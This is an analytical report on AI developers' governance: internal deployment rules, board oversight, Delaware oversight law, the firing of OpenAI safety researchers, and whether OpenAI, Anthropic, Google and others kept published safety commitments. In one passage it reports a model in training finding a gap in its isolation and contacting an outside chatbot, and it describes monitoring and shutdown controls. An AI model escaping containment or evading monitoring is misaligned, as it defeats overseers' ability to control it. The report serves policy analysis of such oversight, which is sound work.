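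Internal use can be riskier than public use. Researchers handle models that haven't finished their safety training, and may run them on a scale that no ordinary customer could afford. OpenAI cites its use of 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. A model that employees use for everyday work can also reach the internet and the company's messages and source code.

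OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different rules for research, internal use and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next:

- **Research.** OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment without internet access. It has built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
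- **Internal use.** Before employees can use a model outside that environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. It then monitors everything the model does.
- **Public release.** OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and looks for misuse afterwards.

This improves on release rules alone, but outsiders join the process late and may never test a model that is never released to the public.

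Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But Anthropic decides this itself, and the model may already be in use. Google announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

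Keeping a powerful model private also has a drawback unrelated to accidents. The company alone would have a powerful tool for research, hacking or persuasion. That might be safer than giving it to everyone, but a company that promised to spread AI's benefits widely would find that promise hard to keep if nobody else could use its best AI.

### Long-term goals with no threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for concentrated power or a race to build AGI, both of which are concerns in OpenAI's Charter. It also has none for AI's effect on jobs.

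OpenAI's criteria partly explain this. Job losses across a whole economy aren't sudden, new jobs may repair some of the damage, and it's hard to measure how much of the damage comes from one model. A rule applied to each model separately will also miss harm that builds up across models. Suppose a developer had to pause any release likely to eliminate more than 1% of jobs. It could release 20 models that each eliminated 0.3%, or 6% in total, without reaching the limit.

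Anthropic goes a little further on power. It mentions sudden changes in the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research. For models that reach this threshold, it recommends controls that would stop even a developer's chief executive from getting around the rules on use. But the threshold concerns how much research a model can do, so a developer could gain enormous political influence through lobbying, government contracts or millions of dependent customers without any of its models coming near it.

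The pace of AI development is a similar case. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It acted because of the July break-in and Astra's hacking ability, not because it had set a limit on how fast AI should advance. If every model had passed its tests, nothing in the framework would have required OpenAI to consider whether society could keep up with them.

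Some people will defend leaving these questions out of a developer's largest decisions. An investor or a voter could fairly ask why a company's executives should decide how many jobs the economy needs, and catastrophes deserve priority because nobody can fix them afterwards. But a developer that says it exists to benefit humanity over the long term needs a better reason for leaving these questions out than that they are hard to measure.

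### Bringing the missing goals into the decision

The easiest change would be to widen the written case for release. OpenAI is moving toward written cases for training as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) can continue. A developer could add a page on who gains power from the model and who might lose work. Executives would then have to state their assumptions, and a later reader could see if they were wrong. But people who want to release a model will usually find benefits to put in the document, so someone else should be assigned to argue against them.

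A required impact assessment would be more thorough. A developer might have to estimate which tasks a model could take over, consult the workers who do them and say how it would help those workers. US environmental law has for decades similarly required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. The agencies can still approve a harmful project, and the studies can take years. Assessing every AI model would be impractical for a company that releases several a month. A yearly assessment of all its models would be cheaper and would catch the gradual job losses that separate assessments miss.

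A fixed share of the budget is simpler to check. The company could promise to devote, say, 5% of its computing power to research into long-term effects, which would keep managers from cutting that work in a bad quarter. But a fixed share can't stop a release, and it doesn't measure what the company learns. OpenAI's monitoring alone could use up such a share without the company learning anything about jobs.

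Tying executives' pay to safety sounds tougher than it is when executives own a lot of stock. Even after giving away the stock they have pledged, an Anthropic founder would keep roughly $4 billion worth at the offering price. If that founder lost a $10 million safety bonus, a rise in the share price of this much would make up for it:

$10 million ÷ $4 billion = 0.25%

The share price can move that much in a few minutes. Bonuses might matter more to managers who own less stock, but a bonus for having few incidents gives them a reason not to report them. Rewarding managers for finding problems early would be better, though that is harder to define.

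The most powerful option is to agree in advance on conditions for slowing down. Anthropic already has a version of this commitment device. It promises to delay models that reach its research threshold, as needed to make them safe, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It promises the same if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

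That leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing there too, but it doesn't promise to, again because it thinks stopping alone might not help. An agreement between developers would address that concern, and OpenAI supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In October it promised concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

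OpenAI's rules for security alarms are a small example of how a good condition might work. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that there is a danger.

An incident in September shows that such a rule also needs someone to carry it out quickly. A model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the work continued for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. The company then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause.

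A similar rule for the pace of development could require a pause if AI doubled the speed of research, unless an outside reviewer agreed within a month that the safeguards were keeping up. The developer would have to choose the reviewer and define the measurement before it knew who would benefit. Investors would object to giving an outsider that much power over revenue, although they could read the condition before buying stock. Their objection might be justified if the measure were badly chosen.

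## What must a board know, and who tells it?

Directors can't enforce a rule about pausing if nobody tells them that it applies. In 2022 OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to delay ChatGPT, but Helen Toner, then a director, says Sam Altman didn't inform the board of the launch. She also accused him of misleading directors "on multiple occasions" about safety processes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Altman denies being dishonest. When the board dismissed him in 2023, most of its evidence came from two executives.

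Boards in other risky industries use committees, auditors and direct lines to staff to learn what managers leave out. AI developers have adopted some of these tools. Delaware law requires directors to make an honest effort to stay informed, though it rarely punishes those whose efforts are poor.

### Why bad news gets lost

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that many directors work part-time and rely on information from management. They argue that a board therefore needs an independent ally inside the company.

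The hours are a real constraint. Suppose an outside director can spend 100 hours a year on safety, and the company releases 25 models and major updates:

100 ÷ 25 = 4 hours per release

Reading the system card for one advanced model can take a long time. A director who isn't a specialist also has to ask someone what the results mean, and that person usually works for the chief executive.

Warnings also pass through several people on their way up. Say a tester, a team leader, the head of safety and the chief executive each have an 80% chance of passing a concern on. The chance that it reaches the board is:

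0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

Nobody has to lie for this to happen. "We ran out of time to test long tasks" can become "testing is substantially complete" after two rounds of editing. If the tester can also reach a director by a separate route that works half the time, the chance rises to:

1 − (0.59 × 0.5) ≈ 70%

That assumes the two routes fail for different reasons. A tester who is afraid of losing their job may use neither.

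Executives can also leave a board out altogether. Schuett and colleagues recount that Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its outside ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members then resigned in 2022. Advisers can do little except resign, whereas directors can refuse to approve anything until they get the facts, and can dismiss an executive who withholds them.

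### What directors need before a release

Directors need test results first, but they learn very little from a statement that the model passed. They also need to know the passing score, who set it and when, how the previous model did, and what the testers had no time to try. For GPT-6.1 Astra, they would have needed its scores on the two evaluations it failed.

Staff who oppose a release should tell the board why in their own words, because a manager who wants to go ahead is the wrong person to summarize their objections. If nobody objects, directors should ask who had the chance to object.

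Board members also need a dated list of unresolved incidents and warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. The lawmakers, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. A list sent straight to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have shown it both the warning and the reply.

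OpenAI has since replayed the break-in through its new monitoring system, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, although it is easier to catch an incident you already know about. Someone still has to decide which alerts to report to the directors.

The commercial case should be in a separate document from the safety case. In the earlier example of the risky model, a memo concluding that "the benefits outweigh the risks" would mix $2 billion of revenue with a 1% chance of disaster. If the documents are separate, a director can see how much the decision depends on the 1% estimate and ask who made it. Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI Group's directors should settle safety issues before they open the commercial document, but Anthropic's directors have to balance safety and commercial interests. Investors would benefit too, because a board should know that a six-week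 delay costs $2 billion before it asks for one over a minor doubt.

### Committees, auditors and the three lines

A board risk committee is a small group of directors who study risk in more depth than the full board can. It works best if its members can meet staff without the chief executive present. Anthropic's safety and risk committee and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are both examples.

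What Microsoft's board learns about responsible AI can depend heavily on the chief executive. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, more than 400 of the company's staff worked on responsible AI by early 2025, and they had reviewed over 900 proposals for sensitive uses. A council led by two senior executives meets every quarter and reports to a board committee through the chief executive.

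Banks and insurers often organize this work with the "three lines" model, and Schuett has proposed in separate work that AI developers adopt it:

1. The teams that create a risk manage it. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and product managers.
2. Risk specialists set the rules, challenge those teams and advise executives.
3. Internal auditors check whether everyone else is doing their job, and report to the board.

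OpenAI's 30-minute rule on security alerts shows the division of labor. Safety specialists write the rule and watch the alerts, and researchers have to obey it. An auditor would pick past alerts at random and measure how long staff took to respond.

Auditors can report failures freely only if the board hires them, sets their budget and decides whether to dismiss them. Even then, a good audit can take months, few auditors understand advanced models, and an audit can confirm that a company follows its procedures without showing that the procedures are good. Schuett and colleagues raise a related concern that adding an ethics board may lead other teams to assess risks less thoroughly because they expect someone else to do it.

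Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should assign similar roles, including that of assuring the board that the safety process works. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing doesn't show how independent a developer's auditor is, and developers have published much more about their committees than about their auditors.

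Outside evaluators don't work for the developer, so they are harder to silence. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation and published a detailed report in late August. But evaluators can see only what the developer shows them. On September 12, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have.

A confidential channel lets staff report concerns without going through their managers. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. An ethics board could take the report to the directors' risk committee and advise the engineer on legal help. Because the board has a formal tie to the company, the engineer could tell it secrets that would be dangerous to publish. But staff have to know about the channel and trust it, and Schuett and colleagues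 warn that such a role "could easily make things worse".

| Tool | What directors learn from it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee on safety | Details the full board has no time for | OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic |
| Risk specialists | Whether a model has crossed a threshold | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft |
| Internal audit of safety work | Whether staff follow the rules in practice | Little public evidence at any developer |
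| Outside evaluators | What people with another employer think | OpenAI and Anthropic, among others |
| Confidential staff channel | What managers didn't pass on | Large developers, under California law |

### What Delaware law requires

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, which courts trace to a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either breach counts as disloyalty, so a company can't excuse its directors from paying damages for it.

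The duty is strictest for what courts call "mission critical" risks. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no process for hearing about food safety.

The case against Boeing's directors is the clearest example. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders used their right to inspect company records, then alleged that:

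- no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety;
- the board set aside no regular time to discuss it;
- managers had no procedure for bringing safety problems to directors;
- after the first crash, the directors treated it mainly as a publicity problem and left the aircraft flying.

In September 2021 the Court of Chancery let the suit go ahead on both grounds. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear certain employees' concerns.

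Few such suits get that far. Shareholders have to set out specific facts before they can question anyone under oath, and usually have to show why it would be pointless to ask the board to sue. They must then prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job and weren't just grossly careless.

OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so a shareholder would struggle to show that either had no oversight system at all. The shareholder would have to prove that directors ignored a warning, which is difficult if the warning stopped with an executive. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user who appeared to be planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to tell the authorities. Its leaders closed the account but didn't report the user, because the case didn't meet their threshold for a "credible and imminent" threat. The user carried out a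 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Seven lawsuits followed, but anyone suing the directors for poor oversight would first have to show that the warning had reached them.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* says the duty "requires attention without specifying conclusions". This creates an awkward incentive, because the legally safest board may be one with a committee, a full calendar and reports that never contain anything alarming.

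Courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks when nobody has broken the law. AI developers have fewer rules to break than Boeing, which had to follow detailed aviation rules. The Hamburg presentation argues that the verdict against Meta and YouTube changes this, because directors can no longer treat harm to users as an ordinary business risk. This argument is a prediction about what Delaware's judges will accept. The presentation also cites *Raine*, a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor.

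A shareholder may need only one share to bring an oversight claim, if they owned it at the right time. The 2% and $2 million ownership thresholds apply only to claims about a public benefit corporation's balancing duty.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Both also studied whether people can still catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, which had become harder with the Astra models. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

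OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

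Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research.

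The researchers replied on October 8 with an open letter to the SSC and OpenAI's other safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each gave a separate account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
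- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies.

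They also deny leaking Astra's design to The Information. They had heard rumors that they were accused of sharing a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised this with them.

OpenAI's position is defensible. A rival would pay a great deal for an unreleased model's design, and disappearing messages make it hard to check what someone sent. The company had also just seen the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But the researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. If so, it may have fired Korbak under a rule nobody had clearly explained to him. OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge.

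The effect on remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. Employees who don't know exactly why Korbak was dismissed will be safest if they tell METR less. Open disagreement seems to have been common before the dismissals, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about slowing the pace of AI development. It would be a bad sign if far fewer signed the next such petition.

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also complained that the company's August reply about Hugging Face had left out two employees' earlier warnings. Those warnings are stronger evidence than the dismissals that the company's channel for raising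 safety concerns failed because, if the report is accurate, executives heard a correct warning and carried on.

The SSC could hire outside lawyers to determine whether any of the three lost their job partly because of what they told METR or a director. It could publish the answer without revealing any model designs. If OpenAI's account is true, doing so would help the company more than another press statement.

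### Can prominent outsiders judge technical risk?

Critics of these boards often say that famous directors can't judge the technology, and their usual example is the blood-testing company Theranos. Its directors included two former US secretaries of state and a future defense secretary, but they failed to stop it from selling unreliable tests. Schuett and colleagues similarly warn that most members of an AI ethics board would lack the very specific expertise needed to review how a company manages risk.

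Anthropic is open to this criticism because neither member of its safety and risk committee has built advanced AI. Its lead independent director, according to KSL, is Reed Hastings of Netflix. But Vas Narasimhan runs a drug company, where executives regularly decide whether trial results justify the risk of side effects. Those decisions are closer to deciding whether to release an AI model than most work in technology is. OpenAI's SSC has more technical expertise, with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano as members.

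Experts can be less independent than other directors. The field is small, so people who understand the most advanced models often used to work for a developer, as Christiano did, own its stock or have friends there. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good information. Ilya Sutskever was probably the most technically qualified director any AI company had in 2023, yet his memo against Altman included claims he hadn't checked.

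A generalist can still ask developers good questions, such as what result would have made them stop, or what they predicted about the last model and whether they were right. But a generalist will have difficulty telling a good answer from a confident bad one. A sensible committee would include at least two specialists, so that no single expert's opinion goes unchallenged, and would have its own money to hire more.

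Pay affects independence too, though perhaps less through stock than people assume. Imagine a director who receives $300,000 a year, $200,000 of it in shares. If she blocks a release and the share price falls by 10%, she loses $20,000 on that year's shares. If the decision also costs her a seat she would have kept for another five years, she loses:

5 × $300,000 = $1.5 million

A director with a large holding would have more to lose from the fall in the share price. Unpaid directors avoid both problems but may spend fewer hours on the job. The most important factor for a director like the one in this example is who decides whether she keeps her seat. The trust decides this for most of Anthropic's directors, while at OpenAI the decision belongs to a Foundation board made up mostly of the same people who sit on the company's board.

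## Have developers kept the commitments they published?

Developers have kept many of their published safety promises, broken a few and rewritten some of the most demanding ones. Outsiders can check much of this record because the promises and most of the revisions are public.

Researchers have systematically checked developers' published commitments several times, but their scores measure different things. A developer can publish a policy without following it, and even a policy it follows may not reduce the danger. None of these checks measured whether the danger decreased.

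### The White House promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on the evidence it had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

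The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, meeting four. Security for model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies scored two-thirds at most, so the average can't exceed 21%.) Companies did best on labeling AI-made audio and images, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically.

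A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and describing security in detail can help thieves. A pass is also weak evidence. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

### The Seoul promises

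In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, as Tech Monitor reported, to stop developing any product whose risks they couldn't control. The frameworks were due by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the companies, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, had not met every part of the promise.

More companies signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 signatories had published a framework and six had not. It scores the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are based only on the frameworks, so they measure how much each company promised, not what it did.

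Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the median company 18%. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The criteria were deliberately strict, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each one would have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without inventing new practices.

### The AI Safety Index

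The broadest check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. No company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

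The index covers conduct as well as promises, but it is the most subjective of these checks because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers adapt their models and add their own safeguards.

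| Developer | White House promises, evidence to 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | Safety Index rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd of 9 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 7th |

OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% could mean that it had done most of what it promised the White House, much of which was easy, while its own framework left it a lot of freedom. The fall doesn't show that OpenAI got worse at keeping its commitments.

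### Missing reports and missing computers

xAI provides one of the clearest breaches. In its framework it promised to share the results of its safety evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports them.

Google's case is more debatable. It had promised the White House to publish safety reports on significant new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, and published a model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Their complaint is reasonable, because the public could use the model before they could read about any risks. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, arguing that the model wasn't advanced enough to need one.

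In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had breached a commitment by finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse.

OpenAI's best-known promise is harder to judge. In July 2023 it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI that is smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a new team to do this work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share.

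The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and has 1,000 now. It owed the research 20 units, which today would be:

20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

OpenAI could still argue that other safety research counts and that it has until July 2027 to meet the commitment. Its announcement didn't explain how anyone would measure the 20%, so outsiders have to rely on what former staff tell reporters.

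### Quiet deletions

A developer can also remove a rule without explaining why. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. Stelling and colleagues compared the two:

- In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted documents.
- In the draft, it promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the final version, it "may" do so.
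- The draft set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, which the final version left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's limits for hacking.

xAI can fairly say that a draft isn't a promise. But the draft was the only framework it had published when the Seoul deadline arrived.

Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer in 2025. The earlier version named three internal councils that oversaw safety decisions, but the new version replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also defined one danger level as AI that roughly doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version defined it as AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with historical rates.

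These edits don't show that either company became less careful, and Google has since added an approval step before broad deployment. However, in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still couldn't tell which body at Google could halt a release if executives disagreed. Unless a company publishes its reasons for an edit, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or just wanted fewer constraints.

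### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with a log of the changes. PC Gamer quotes the original pledge, under which the policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. The main revisions since then went in both directions:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of every three | Looser |
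| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next danger level in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause whatever rivals do | Looser |
| February 2026 | Requires regular public risk reports | Stricter |
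| April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Shows full risk reports to at least 200 staff instead of all regular staff | Looser |

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. It argued that the main danger at the level the standard covers was many people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. That may be right, but a company that had found the old rule too hard to meet could have given the same explanation.

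The February 2026 change attracted more criticism. Anthropic said openly that it would no longer promise to pause alone. It now promises only to delay, under conditions that depend on what its rivals do.

Less than nine months later, in a filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which is similar to a danger threshold in the old policy (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The old pledge would have required a pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

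Anthropic then slowed down. On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

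In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and says he hopes to formalize them. Two days after his announcement, Anthropic's website still had the July version of the policy. He also writes that a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

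*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay, which may reassure investors who worry about such delays. An open-ended pause would cost much more, though, so the jump is weak evidence of how investors would react to one.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It stopped collecting evidence in early June, before OpenAI paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2026, the two leading developers promised less restraint than they once had but sometimes exercised more. That is better than the reverse, but because they slowed down voluntarily, they can speed up again whenever they choose.

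### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework let the company justify a release by showing that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model could be exempt if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

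Anthropic's policy had this kind of escape clause even before the company dropped its pledge. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

Such clauses spare a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, but they can also let standards slip step by step. Suppose two developers each allow themselves to release a model that is up to 10% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of:

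1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

The risk has more than doubled, even though no single release looks reckless. OpenAI's test of overall risk should prevent this increase, but only if OpenAI measures risk from a fixed starting point rather than from its rival's last release.

### Promises that got stronger

Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic has since made this promise to the reviewers of its risk reports. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company. This is an improvement, although the policy seldom requires such a review unless the trust asks for one.

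Anthropic also followed through on its September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with them. The evaluators' freedom to publish their findings will matter as much as their access.

### Should a rule change when the evidence does?

Developers have good reasons to revise old rules. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models did little more than chat. Anthropic says it later found the danger thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

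Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND found that security able to stop the most capable states' hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the required safeguards so loosely that any model would pass. It argues that this would have defeated the purpose, and it is right, because a company misleads people less by openly dropping a rule than by keeping the wording and making it meaningless.

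Anthropic's supporters can also point out that the policy, while it lasted, pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only if the developer keeps it even when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" as a reason for the change, though competition was the most predictable pressure on the pledge. An Anthropic employee who defended the rewrite conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

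The critics have the stronger argument, even though Anthropic changed its pledge openly and before the pledge forced it to stop. Like a government that says it will never protect houses on a flood plain and then changes its mind, the company benefited from its promise before reconsidering it. Researchers who joined because of the pledge can't take back the two years of work they did under it, even if they leave.

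The two sides could still agree on better rules for changing a developer's policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It could instead tighten its policy immediately but loosen it only after six months' notice, or only for models it hasn't started training. It could then learn from new evidence but couldn't rewrite a rule to release a model that was ready to sell. However, a bad rule might delay a harmless model for six months.

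### Five questions to ask about any promise

An outsider can learn a lot about a promise by asking five questions:

1. **Is it specific?** Does it name an action, or only an attitude?
2. **Is it dated?** Is there a day after which the company has clearly failed?
3. **Is it measurable?** Could someone outside the company check the result?
4. **Is it hard to amend?** Does anyone else have to agree to a change?
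5. **Is it enforceable?** Can someone with a reason to act do something about a breach?

OpenAI's computing pledge is one test case, and a goal Anthropic set in February 2026 is another. Anthropic aimed to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, its internal methods had to match what participants in its public reward program could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programs it ran between April and September.

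| Question | OpenAI's 20% pledge | Anthropic's testing goal |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Partly: a clear percentage, but no rule for what counts | Yes |
| Dated? | Yes, four years | Yes |
| Measurable? | Only by OpenAI | Partly: a clear comparison, but Anthropic makes it |
| Hard to amend? | No | No |
| Enforceable? | No obvious enforcer | No obvious enforcer |
| Result | Reportedly not kept while the team existed | Kept, by Anthropic's account, about three months early |

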